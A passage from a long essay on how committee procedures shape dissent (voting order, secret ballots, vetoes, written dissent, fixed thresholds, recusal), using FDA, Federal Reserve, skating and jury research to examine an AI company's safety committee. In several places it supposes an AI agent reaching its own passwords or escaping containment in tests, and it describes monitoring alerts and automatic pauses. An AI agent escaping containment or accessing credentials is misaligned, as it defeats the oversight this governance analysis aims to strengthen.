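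In the votes that Urfalino and Costa studied, 15 members visibly changed their votes during the meeting. Ten of them did so when a panel voted again on the painkiller Bextra, after a colleague had complained about the number of abstentions. The other changes mostly followed comments or renewed discussion, so they could have resulted from honest persuasion. Transcripts don't show whether a member changed her mind while waiting for her turn.

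Voting aloud also let members give ambiguous answers. In 2005 an FDA panel voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx back on the market, but four of the 17 had said things like "Yes, but only for children." The vote would have been 13 to 15 without those four, by Urfalino and Costa's count. If Ruth approved Paul's plan "with close monitoring", a chair could count her as supporting a plan she wouldn't accept as written. Once FDA panels had to choose between yes, no and abstain before explaining themselves, abstentions rose from 0.5% of votes to 4.1%.

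### Did the decisions improve?

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* studies the same reform using transcripts of 563 meetings. Most of its measures of discussion improved. Members covered a wider range of topics, as measured by how far apart their words were in meaning. They directed more of their questions to one another, and the quieter members did a larger share of the talking. The analysis attributes just over half of the fall in unanimity to this broader discussion. The proposed explanation is that members who can't see how others vote before casting their own votes have to find out beforehand what the others know.

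| Study | Questions | Unanimous when voting in turn | Unanimous when voting simultaneously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newham and Midjord | 813 | 48% | 29% |
| Urfalino and Costa | 121 | 45% | 36% |
| *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* | 1,091 | 45% | 26% |

In the largest of these studies, unanimity still fell to about 32% after adjustment for drug type, the question and panel membership. This matters because the FDA followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations but 81.8% of those that only a majority supported.

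The same study also examined the drugs that the panels recommended and the FDA approved. Companies later withdrew 6 of 70 drugs (8.6%) from the period when members voted in turn, and 5 of 145 (3.4%) from the period after the change, for reasons of safety or effectiveness. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, 14 of 43 from before the change later received one, compared with 6 of 68 from after it. The panels recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they hadn't simply become stricter.

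With so few withdrawals, that difference could easily be due to chance. The fall in warnings is harder to dismiss, and it remained after correcting for the shorter time newer drugs had been on sale. But every panel changed its procedure at once, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in the same years. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, also found that discussion made FDA panels considerably more accurate, but changing the rules of discussion did not always help.

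Drug panel members work for different institutions and meet in public. Colleagues at an AI company have more to lose by disagreeing, so hiding votes until everyone has voted could help them more. But it could also help them less, because seven people who share an office may know how everyone leans before the meeting starts, and a simultaneous vote would then conceal very little.

### Who speaks first

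Even when members vote simultaneously, someone has to speak first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examines meetings from 1997 to 2005 in which an FDA panel on heart and circulatory devices had a divided vote. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously.

If late speakers had merely copied the others, they should have ended up in the majority. More likely, early speakers persuade the undecided, and the majority has already formed by the time a late speaker raises a different point. However, the study left out unanimous votes, where copying would be most complete. It also covered only one panel, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds, speaking sixth puts Ruth at a disadvantage even with a simultaneous vote.

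Grant panels are useful for studying discussion because their reviewers submit scores before they meet. *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores* (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010) compared scores from before and after NIH meetings. The two sets of scores were closely related, but discussion made a practical difference to just over 13% of applications.

Those changes could have come from learning. *Your Comments Are Meaner Than Your Score* (Pier et al., 2017) tested this by giving the same applications to four panels of experienced NIH reviewers. Discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced agreement between panels. If it had mainly brought out facts about the applications, the panels should have moved closer together. Instead, each seems to have settled on its own view, partly by discussing what a given score should mean. Unanimity on a committee may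 therefore be evidence only that its members have talked to each other.

Some people are also more easily swayed than others. In *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (Teplitskiy et al., 2019), 277 medical school faculty scored research proposals, then saw invented scores from anonymous "other reviewers". Women revised their scores 13% more often than men, and very highly cited scientists revised theirs 24% less often than others. The reviewers never met and nobody could punish them, so compliance is an unlikely explanation. The gap could be wider in a meeting, where status is visible. A member who speaks first and never changes their mind can influence other members' votes as well as casting their own.

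A chair could ask for written views before the meeting and invite the most junior member to speak first. The written views would later show which members had changed their minds, though not whether they had good reasons.

### Four degrees of secrecy

The FDA considered secret ballots but rejected them because it wanted to know which expert held which opinion. Urfalino and Costa give a further reason, drawing on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A voter is *dependent* if someone who sees her vote can reward or punish her for it, and a secret ballot prevents this. But a voter may also gain from the decision itself, as when a doctor owns shares in the company that makes the drug. Urfalino and Costa call this *collusion*, even if nobody has made a deal, and a secret ballot doesn't reduce it.

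Ruth's fear of an executive is a form of dependence, while her affection for Paul and her shares in the company act more like collusion. The FDA's critics prefer open votes because they mainly suspect panel members of sharing the drug companies' interests. Committees at AI companies have problems with both dependence and shared interests.

| Who can see a member's vote | What this helps with | What problem remains |
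|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody can punish or reward her for it | Friendship and shared profits still matter, and outsiders can't detect favours |
| The committee | Managers and the project's team can't be sure how she voted | Members can trade favours, hold grudges or tell others |
| Management | Managers can notice a member who never objects | The people who can punish her know whom to punish |
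| The public | Outsiders can detect favours and may defend a dissenter | Members may vote to impress the audience |

Votes that only management can see seem to be the worst arrangement for a frightened member, because her boss knows how she voted and the people who might defend her don't. Showing votes only to the committee protects her better, as long as nobody reveals them. Secrecy can also fail by accident, as it did when reviewers' names leaked from OpenReview.

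A secret ballot works only if the secrecy is compulsory. If Ruth were free to show her ballot, an executive could ask to see it, and if she refused, he would infer how she had voted.

### Voting to look competent

A committee member whom nobody can punish may still care what people think of her judgement. In economists' models, the effect of this concern on committees depends on whether members know how good their own judgement is.

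Suppose that half of all reviewers are skilled and always read a plan correctly, while the other half are no more accurate than a coin toss. Nobody knows which kind Ruth and Omar are, including Ruth and Omar. Each votes on their own reading, and an outsider sees both votes without knowing whether the plan is safe. Two skilled reviewers would always agree, so a disagreement proves that at least one is unskilled. To the outsider, the chance that Ruth is skilled rises from 50% to 60% if the votes match and falls to 33% if they differ. The same is true for Omar, so both look better if they agree, whichever verdict they agree on.

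This example simplifies a result from *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007). Members who care about their reputations have a reason to settle their differences in private and present a united front. Publishing such a committee's votes might produce a run of unanimous decisions while the real argument takes place out of view.

Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, considered members who know how good they are. Suppose that four plans in five are safe. An unskilled reviewer who knows her reading is worthless does best to approve everything, so only skilled reviewers vote to halt. An outsider who sees a halt vote can then be certain it came from a skilled reviewer, while a reviewer who approves has only a 44% chance of being skilled. This tempts unskilled reviewers to vote to halt occasionally so that they look skilled. In Levy's model, public votes therefore encourage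 members to go against what everyone expects, which could lead to false halts.

Levy found that when votes are secret, members lean towards whichever outcome the voting rule already favours. If approval requires nearly everyone's consent, they refuse more often, because a wrong approval would embarrass nearly all of them, while outsiders couldn't tell whose vote had caused a refusal.

In both examples, the outsider judges the vote without knowing whether the plan was safe. A reviewer who approved a plan that soon failed would look foolish no matter how many colleagues had agreed with her. But if the committee halts a plan, the outsider may never learn whether it was safe, so an unskilled reviewer risks less by objecting.

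### Anonymous scores in figure skating

After the vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics, skating officials stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. They hoped this would disrupt secret bargains, since judges have less reason to make a deal with someone who can't prove that she kept her side of it.

The reform also made favouritism harder to measure, because researchers could no longer compare a judge's marks for compatriots with the other judges' marks. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz (2014) instead compared skaters' scores with and without a compatriot on the panel. The difference includes both the compatriot's generosity and any extra marks from trades with other judges. According to Science News, the data cover 16 competitions from before the reform and 23 from the first two seasons after it. Zitzewitz found that the advantage of having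 a compatriot on the panel grew by about 20% after the reform.

At the same time, officials changed how they combined the marks, so anonymity may not have caused the whole increase. But the result is strong evidence that anonymity didn't stop favouritism. Judges who wanted to help a compatriot or please their own federation could still do so, and journalists and fans could no longer catch them. Zitzewitz recommended publishing each judge's marks again, and the sport resumed doing so in 2016.

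A secret ballot would likewise hide favouritism on a safety committee. If Ruth approved all of Paul's projects and rejected similar ones from other teams, no one could find the pattern in the records. But the skating judges' main problem was favouritism, not fear of the consequences of an honest mark, so we can learn little from the reform about how much secrecy would help a frightened reviewer.

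### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The US Federal Reserve moved in the opposite direction, toward openness. Its interest-rate committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 most of them learned that typed transcripts had survived. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and it later extended the policy to new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they knew it would be published.

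The transcripts show more disagreement than the votes do. Meade (2005) found that in the years around the change, members voiced disagreement with the proposed policy about 30% of the time but formally dissented only about 7.5% of the time. Some had presumably changed their minds by the time they voted, and others may have felt that voicing their disagreement in a closed room was enough.

Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, warned Congress that publicity would reduce meetings to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) found some support for this, as members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after 1993.

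Formal dissents changed too, but only among some members. The committee includes governors, who work in the same building as the chairman, and presidents of regional banks, who work in other cities. Thornton and Wheelock (2014) counted dissents back to 1957. Their figures imply that governors cast 204 of the 373 dissents before 1994 (55%) and 4 of the 76 from 1994 to 2013 (5%).

The timing is consistent with publicity having an effect, but the count can't prove it because other things about the Fed also changed over those decades. Governors could also settle their differences with the chairman in private. Former governor Laurence Meyer recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. If more of the argument took place in those visits, the published record would show less disagreement than there was on the committee.

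Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both good and bad effects of publicity. They used software to sort the words spoken at 149 of Greenspan's meetings into topics. To separate the effect of publicity from changes in the economy, they compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings, reasoning that newer members had more reputation still to build.

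The result differed between parts of the meeting. In the opening discussion of the economy, which members prepare for weeks in advance, newer members used more figures and covered more topics once they knew about the transcripts. In the later discussion of what to do, where Greenspan spoke first and the others had to respond, newer members spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less language of dissent. Publicity seems to have made them prepare more and argue less.

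Hansen, McMahon and Prat then measured whose topics the other members went on to discuss. Newer members became more influential after the change, especially over Greenspan, which suggests that the benefit of extra preparation at least made up for the loss of debate. But members can influence what a committee discusses without changing how it votes. On a safety committee, a junior member might research the passwords thoroughly, describe them well in the opening discussion, and then fall silent when the chair proposes approval.

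The pattern among newer members fits Visser and Swank's model better than Levy's, perhaps because people new to a job are less sure of their own ability. The Fed's five-year publication delay also limits how far its experience applies to an AI company. Such a delay would do little to protect a reviewer from colleagues who heard her speak, and the AI model she objected to would be obsolete before the public could read what she said.

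### Guessing a secret vote

A secret ballot often fails to hide how members of a small committee voted, because a unanimous result reveals every member's vote. If seven members each approve nine plans in ten, independently of one another, 48% of the committee's decisions will be unanimous. Urfalino and Costa make this point about the FDA, where 45% of the votes they studied from before the reform were unanimous. They suspect that a secret ballot would have produced fewer unanimous results, but not few enough to make secrecy reliable.

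A result of six to one isn't much safer, since everyone knows which member understands containment.

Announcing the decision without the count would protect her better. If the committee approved the plan, nobody outside it could tell whether the vote was seven to nothing or four to three. But the chief executive also wouldn't know if three of the seven members had wanted to stop. Since he can ignore the committee's advice, that may be the most useful thing he could have learned from the vote.

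OpenAI's framework describes no ballot for the SAG. The nearest equivalent would be for members to submit unsigned opinions before the meeting and for the chair to read them all aloud. Ruth would then not have to speak after Omar, and the committee would hear her objection before anyone had agreed with him. But only one person on the committee is likely to have noticed the passwords, so mentioning them would probably identify her. She could hide her identity by writing only that the containment looks weak, but then her colleagues would have no particular reason to believe her.

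## Majority votes, single vetoes and written dissent

How much harm withheld objections do depends partly on how many halt votes it takes to stop a project. Suppose each of seven members has a 0.7 chance of recognising an unsafe project and a 0.3 chance of wrongly seeing danger in a safe one. If they vote independently of one another and a halt takes k votes, the chance of a halt is

P(halt) = Σ C(7, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(7 − j), summed from j = k to j = 7

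Here p is the chance that a member votes to halt, and C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j members from seven. If every member votes as she believes, p is 0.7 for an unsafe project. If members withhold 40% of their objections, p falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. They withhold the same share of mistaken objections, so for a safe project p falls from 0.3 to 0.18.

| Halt votes needed | Unsafe projects halted, nothing withheld | Safe projects halted, nothing withheld | Unsafe projects halted, 40% withheld | Safe projects halted, 40% withheld |
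|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (majority) | 87% | 13% | 33% | 2% |
| 3 | 97% | 35% | 62% | 12% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 67% | 87% | 37% |
| 1 (single-member veto) | 99.98% | 92% | 98% | 75% |

Under majority rule, the committee goes from stopping most unsafe projects to stopping a third of them. Adding members would make this worse. A majority of a fifteen-member committee stops 95% of unsafe projects when members withhold nothing, but only 26% when they withhold 40% of their objections. Larger committees do worse than smaller ones once members withhold more than about 29% of their objections, because each member is then more likely to approve an unsafe project than to vote against it.

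The committee could partly compensate by lowering the number of votes needed to halt a project. If two votes are enough, it again halts 87% of unsafe projects, as it would by majority if everyone spoke freely, but it also halts 37% of safe projects instead of 13%.

Suppose that 10 in every 100 projects are unsafe and members withhold 40% of their objections. Under a majority rule, the committee misses about seven of the ten unsafe projects and halts two safe ones. If two votes are enough to halt a project, it misses about one and halts 33 safe projects, and if any single member can veto, it misses almost none and halts 68. For each additional unsafe project caught, moving from a majority to two votes halts about six more safe projects, and moving from two votes to one halts about 31 more. That may be worthwhile if missing an unsafe project could kill people and halting a safe one means another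 fortnight of tests. But a company whose committee stopped three-quarters of its safe projects would probably soon abolish the veto or send the committee fewer projects.

### Shared mistakes and shared fear

The calculation relies on the same assumption as the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to voters who are each right with the same probability, above one half, and whose votes are statistically independent. A majority of such voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

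Statistical independence means that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Members can vote independently, in the sense that each follows her own reading of the evidence, and still lack statistical independence because they all learned containment from the same teacher.

Karge (2026) writes in *Bridging Dependence* that researchers commonly model such dependence by adding an opinion leader who influences the voters but doesn't vote. Suppose Omar, the senior engineer, briefs the committee without voting and is right 70% of the time. Each member adopts his view half the time and otherwise relies on her own judgment. Every member is still right 70% of the time, but the majority now halts 75% of unsafe projects instead of 87%. Even a committee of a hundred would be right hardly more often than Omar alone.

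The political scientist Krishna Ladha extended the Condorcet jury theorem to dependent votes in 1992. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains that Ladha found strong positive correlation between votes can prevent a majority from becoming almost certain to be right, however large the group, while negative dependence between groups can make the majority more accurate. A committee may therefore gain more from one member trained in a rival approach to containment than from three more of Omar's former students. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) likewise argues that there is little point in adding voters whose votes are highly correlated.

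A veto is less vulnerable to Omar's influence, because only one member has to see the danger for herself. In the same example it would still halt more than 98% of unsafe projects. But if Paul's team left a weak test out of its documents, all seven members could miss the flaw, and then no voting rule would help.

Members may also all stay silent on the same projects, because their fear depends on who is backing them. The table instead assumes that each member withholds objections independently. Suppose members speak freely about 60% of projects, but nobody votes against the other 40%, which a powerful executive is pushing. They still withhold 40% of their objections overall, but a single-member veto now halts 60% of unsafe projects instead of 98%, and a majority vote halts 52% instead of 33%. The veto's advantage shrinks from 65 percentage points to 8, and every project the executive wants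 goes through under both rules.

This also affects how much an executive or a board should trust a unanimous approval. Suppose that on one project in ten, fear makes all seven members approve whatever they think. A unanimous approval is then only 1.7 times as likely for a safe project as for an unsafe one. A six-to-one approval is 69 times as likely for a safe project, because the single objection shows that members were free to object.

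*When Consensus Acquits* applies similar reasoning to courts whose judges may be under someone else's control. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, whose rules required acquittal in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. An AI company wouldn't want to reject every plan that nobody criticises, but it could send unanimous approvals of important projects to a second group of reviewers.

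### Why a member might not use her veto

A committee that must be unanimous to proceed gives every member a veto, just as a jury that must be unanimous to convict gives one to every juror. Approving an unsafe project corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that if jurors vote strategically, the unanimity rule may fail to protect innocent defendants, and larger juries may even convict them more often. Most people would instead expect the rule to protect the innocent but let more guilty people go.

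To see why, suppose Ruth only wants the committee to be right, considers both errors equally bad, and initially thinks the plan is as likely to be safe as unsafe. She then sees a danger. Her veto changes the outcome only if the other six members all approve. If each of them follows their own reading, their approval means that six people saw no danger, and the chance that the plan is unsafe is only about 1.4%, so she approves it.

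But if everyone reasoned like this, nobody would use the veto, and Ruth could learn nothing from the six approvals. She should then trust her own reading and object. In the model, the equilibrium lies between these extremes, and each member who sees a danger still approves about 70% of the time. The committee then halts 81% of unsafe projects and 48% of safe ones. A majority rule would halt 87% and 13%, so here the veto rule lets more unsafe projects through and halts more safe ones. With fifteen members, the share of unsafe projects approved under the veto rule rises from 19% to 21%.

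*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others needed a unanimous vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes better than group decisions, so the study is better evidence that people sometimes reason this way than that vetoes do more harm than good.

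The problem would disappear if the members honestly described their readings before voting, because Ruth wouldn't have to guess what six approvals meant. But having a veto may not lead them to do so. Feddersen said in an interview for *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion "as well as some people have thought".

Social pressure gives members another reason not to use a veto. Paul's annoyance is spread across four members if they vote against his project together, but Ruth bears all of it if she stops the project alone, and everyone knows whom to blame for the missed launch. A secret ballot does little to hide who objected if only one member was likely to. The 98% in the table is based on the assumption that members withhold no more objections under a veto than under majority rule, which may be too generous. If they withheld 80% of their objections,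 the veto would halt 65% of unsafe projects and 35% of safe ones. A committee that needed three votes to halt a project, and whose members still withheld only 40%, would halt nearly as many unsafe projects (62%) and far fewer safe ones (12%).

A veto gives a member more influence than a majority vote when she expects everyone else to keep quiet. If each of the other six members has a 10% chance of objecting, Ruth's vote decides the outcome 1.5% of the time under majority rule and 53% of the time under a single-member veto. In the earlier model of future dealings, she would have to value preventing the harm at 271 before she objected under majority rule. With a veto, 22 would be enough, even if the penalty for objecting alone were three times as large. When the others may well object, however, each member can be tempted to leave the unpleasant job to someone else.

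The veto is most useful when only one member understands the danger. Suppose Ruth has a 0.9 chance of spotting the problem with the passwords and each of her colleagues has a 0.1 chance. If they vote without discussing it, a majority rule would halt the project about 1% of the time and a single-member veto 95%. Ruth could persuade the others in a discussion, but they would need to understand her point or trust her more than they trust Paul.

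*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay on an early version of OpenAI's rules, recommends giving separate vetoes to four groups and argues that this would have prevented the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in the cold but had no veto. The case for a veto is less clear than this suggests, because the company itself had something close to one. NASA was unwilling to launch against the company's advice, but pressure within the company kept its managers from using this power. Its vice-president of engineering initially opposed the launch, then gave way after a more senior manager told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

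### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

OpenAI has proposed a procedure that combines written dissent with vetoes in its guidelines of 28 September 2026 on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to justify putting a system into use, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). OpenAI wants to apply them earlier, to the training run.

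OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. It presents the guidelines as initial practices that the company thinks safety cases should include and expects to revise. The fullest press account is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. It gives the steps as follows:

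1. The training team writes a safety case that covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone else writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team has to respond to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
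5. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

Under the Safety Advisory Group's procedure, a member's objection can disappear between drafts of a recommendation. The new guidelines address this with a written dissent, a separate document that the training team can't simply ignore. Oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee should have access to the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to check it. A leader who approves a run despite a strong dissent therefore risks having to explain the decision later, at least if the dissent is filed with the safety case.

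Assigning someone to write the dissent also means she doesn't have to decide whether to object. If Ruth has that job, Paul knows she had to criticise his plan. But he can still see how hard she tried, and she still needs his team's computers. She could fill three pages with minor faults and mention the passwords near the end. It is unclear who chooses the writer or whether she comes from the team whose run she is criticising. If she does, she may depend on the same manager as the people who have to answer her.

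The procedure also does not protect a dissenter from dismissal. Three days after publishing the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, according to Korbak and colleagues. Whatever the reason, the next person to write a dissent will probably remember the timing.

The leaders who hold the vetoes have less to fear from Paul than Ruth does. They can refuse him computers more easily than he can refuse them. But they work closely with one another and the chief executive, and share responsibility for releasing models on time. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, the research leaders responsible for a run must also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this.

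This gives a research leader a reason to take the safety case seriously, but makes that leader's veto almost redundant, because a leader who thought the run was too dangerous could choose not to propose it. If the other two leaders each have a 0.7 chance of recognising an unsafe run and withhold 40% of their objections, their vetoes stop 66% of unsafe runs, compared with 80% for three separate vetoes. If all three leaders withhold 80% of their objections, their vetoes stop only 36%, about as many as the majority of seven in the first table. Even these figures assume that the leaders make mistakes independently, although they all read the same safety case.

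Performance reviews could also discourage leaders from delaying unsafe runs, because a delay shows up in this quarter's results, while an unsafe run may cause no visible harm for years, or ever. Lowering a leader's rating after an incident gives the leader a reason to prevent incidents, but also to classify them as minor.

The vetoes may be less separate than their holders' job titles suggest. In July, Chen (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. If the leaders who hold the research and safety vetoes both report to that executive, he or she can pressure both of them. It is also unclear whether the chief executive can overrule a veto.

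There is some reason to think that senior leaders might use their vetoes. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, has called for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence, as Lehane (2026) noted in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), reprinted from the *New York Times* a day or two after the guidelines appeared, reports that the two employees who warned about security before the Hugging Face attack had written to top executives, who put the release date first. If the veto holders treat deadlines the same way, they won't use their vetoes. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed any run vetoed under the guidelines.

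A veto can also change who gets the job. An executive who might tolerate a blunt adviser may be reluctant to give the same person the power to stop a training run. The company could then give the veto to a complacent manager who notices fewer problems and may be less useful than a sharp critic who has to persuade people.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Many organisations try to make dissent easier by appointing a *devil's advocate*, someone who argues against a proposal whatever she thinks of it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared this with sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and exchanged arguments with what seemed to be three other people. In fact the experimenters had written all the arguments in advance.

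Two of the supposed others agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third, person B, either agreed or argued for a high award. When B argued for a high award, some participants believed B was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and noted which were the participants' own and which repeated something they had read.

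The devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to think of more support for the view they already held. This could have been because they didn't know what the advocate really believed. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) therefore also varied what people knew about the advocate's beliefs. Some groups knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and others didn't know either way. The researchers also measured the number and quality of the solutions proposed. Sincere dissent again worked better. According to Varol's (2018) summary of the research, there was little meaningful difference in original thinking between groups with an appointed devil's advocate and groups with no dissenter.

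In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that it isn't possible to argue properly with someone who is only pretending. Paul's team could answer each of Ruth's points without wondering whether she had a reason to be worried. Nemeth also said that one person who challenges a unanimous majority frees others to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. So a sincere objection to Paul's plan, even a mistaken one, might make it easier for Ruth to bring up the passwords.

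These findings are a reason to worry about OpenAI's written dissent, but they don't show that it will fail. The experiments measured how widely people thought, not whether they found a particular flaw. If Ruth writes that the agent can reach its own passwords, an engineer can check the claim whether or not she is worried. The participants were also strangers with nothing at stake, whereas a training team that has worked on a run for months may resist a sincere critic more than an appointed one.

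Requiring the writer to give an independent assessment of the risk may also help, because she has to state what she believes, while a devil's advocate only has to make a case. She might conclude that most of her objections are minor but that one should stop the run. The veto holders would then know which objections she took seriously. The company could go further by collecting everyone's written views first and giving the job to someone who already has doubts. Her objections would then be sincere, and Paul would still know that somebody had asked her to object. But a frightened employee might hide her doubts to avoid the job.

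### Thresholds fixed in advance

A committee can also agree on what will trigger a halt before anyone knows which project it will affect. Suppose it decides in January that any agent that reaches a live password during testing will stop running. In June, Paul's agent reaches one. Ruth only has to record what happened, and Paul can't reasonably accuse her of choosing to stop his project. If she wants to let the project continue, she has to argue for an exception.

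The safety policies of the leading AI companies already use this idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies it compares set conditions for halting development and deployment if a company's protections are insufficient. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, reaching a threshold may oblige a company to add safeguards, while the most serious thresholds can lead to a pause in development. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that its Astra model had to undergo before wider use inside the company, according to Lehane.

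The automatic pause in the September guidelines leaves the least to personal choice, because the run stops if nobody responds to a priority alert. But the reports describe a deadline for acknowledging the alert, not for resolving it. An engineer who didn't want to interrupt a friend's run could acknowledge the alert in time and then do nothing about it.

OpenAI's August rule is stricter, because only proof of a false alarm avoids the pause. However, a dangerous agent could still have about an hour before the pause. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying, and the teams on call then have another 30 minutes.

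Thresholds mostly move social pressure to earlier decisions, such as where to set the limit and which tests count. Suppose a company will halt any agent that escapes in more than 2 of 100 test runs, and Paul's agent has a true escape rate of 3%. It has a 42% chance of passing by luck. If a sympathetic tester lets Paul repeat all 100 runs and keep the better result, that chance rises to 66%. Nobody has voted dishonestly or withheld an objection, and the minutes would show that the agent met the standard. The rule therefore has to fix the number of tests in advance and require the team to report all of them.

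A committee also can't set thresholds for dangers that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's stated reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 fell outside its framework's capability thresholds, so the company might have released the model if it had relied on the thresholds alone. Members still need a way to stop a project that meets every written standard, and they will feel the usual pressures when they use it. Those pressures may be stronger, because Paul can now say he followed all the rules.

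Companies can change their thresholds too. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training, and OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A member who defends a threshold may then have to answer the argument that competitors have none. Lehane called on governments to set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, and on companies to meet them even if that slows progress. A shared limit would make that argument harder to use against Ruth, since Paul's rivals would have to stop at the same point. His own executives also couldn't move it the week before a launch.

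## Recusal, outside members and appointment

A company can also change who votes without changing its voting rule. It can excuse members who have a conflict of interest, bring in outsiders, choose reviewers by lot, or give members terms that an annoyed executive can't cut short.

### Leaving the room or abstaining

Recusal deals mainly with existing ties. If Ruth only abstains from the vote on her friend Paul's plan, she can still speak and hear what everyone says about him, whereas recusal requires her to leave the room. The University of North Carolina's *Office of Human Research Ethics SOP 2102* requires an institutional review board member with a conflict to leave before the board deliberates. Brown University's *Institutional Review Board Member and Consultant Conflict of Interest Policy* lets a member with a conflict attend the discussion only to answer the board's questions, and bars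 them from the room during the vote.

Leaving, unlike abstaining, also reduces the number of members present, which can lower the number of approvals needed. On a committee of eight where approval takes a majority of the members present, Paul needs five approvals if Ruth abstains but only four if she leaves. On a committee of seven, he needs four either way. At Brown, a recused member doesn't count towards the quorum, and an alternate can vote in her place.

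The other members' freedom to speak probably matters more. Someone who thinks Paul cuts corners is unlikely to say so in front of his friend. But Ruth leaving the room may not be enough either. Swedish reviewers did not score applicants they were associated with, yet those applicants still did better than their publications predicted. Ruth's colleagues would likewise know they were judging her friend, and they would still see her at lunch.

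The main drawback of recusal is that the committee loses what Ruth knows. In the earlier example where she is the only member likely to spot the problem with the passwords, a single-member veto stops the project 95% of the time if she takes part and 47% if she doesn't. Both universities let the board ask a conflicted member for information, but people who haven't noticed the passwords won't ask about them. A safety committee could have her hand in a list of technical concerns before she leaves. She might leave some out because of friendship, but the others could check whatever she listed.

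Such a list would also make it harder to use recusal as a polite way to withhold an objection. Brown's members may recuse themselves for any reason, so a member who sees a danger but wants to avoid an argument could step aside without anyone learning of her concern.

### Ties that the definitions miss

The two universities list different relationships as conflicts:

| Ruth's situation | UNC | Brown |
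|---|---|---|
| She owns $6,000 of shares in the company whose product the study tests | Conflict | Conflict |
| Her husband works on the study | Conflict | Conflict |
| Her own research uses a competing technology | Conflict if it could compromise her judgement | Not listed |
| The investigator is her boss | Not listed | Conflict |
| She is the investigator's boss | Conflict | Not listed |
| The investigator is a close friend | Not listed | Not listed |
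| She hopes for a job on the investigator's team | Not listed | Not listed |

Both rules also have a broader clause that could cover the last two rows. At UNC, a member has a conflict if she believes for any other reason that she can't review the study independently. Brown's definition includes any interest that others could perceive as compromising her judgement. In practice, both clauses depend on the member to speak up, and a friend who thinks she is being fair has no reason to.

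At Brown, an investigator can ask in writing for the board to exclude a member, and the chair decides. This protects against a rival wrongly halting a study, but not against a friend failing to halt one that should be stopped, because investigators have no reason to ask for a friend's exclusion.

The drafters had good reasons to focus on money and job titles, which an administrator can check. Friendship is a matter of degree, and a rule against it might leave a small committee with no members. Brown University doesn't treat membership of the same department as a conflict in itself. A company could instead list facts that usually accompany a close tie, such as having co-written a paper in the past three years, sharing a manager, or having applied to join the team under review. It couldn't copy UNC's $5,000 limit on shares, because most of its own staff would exceed it.

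### Boards that can recommend stopping a clinical trial

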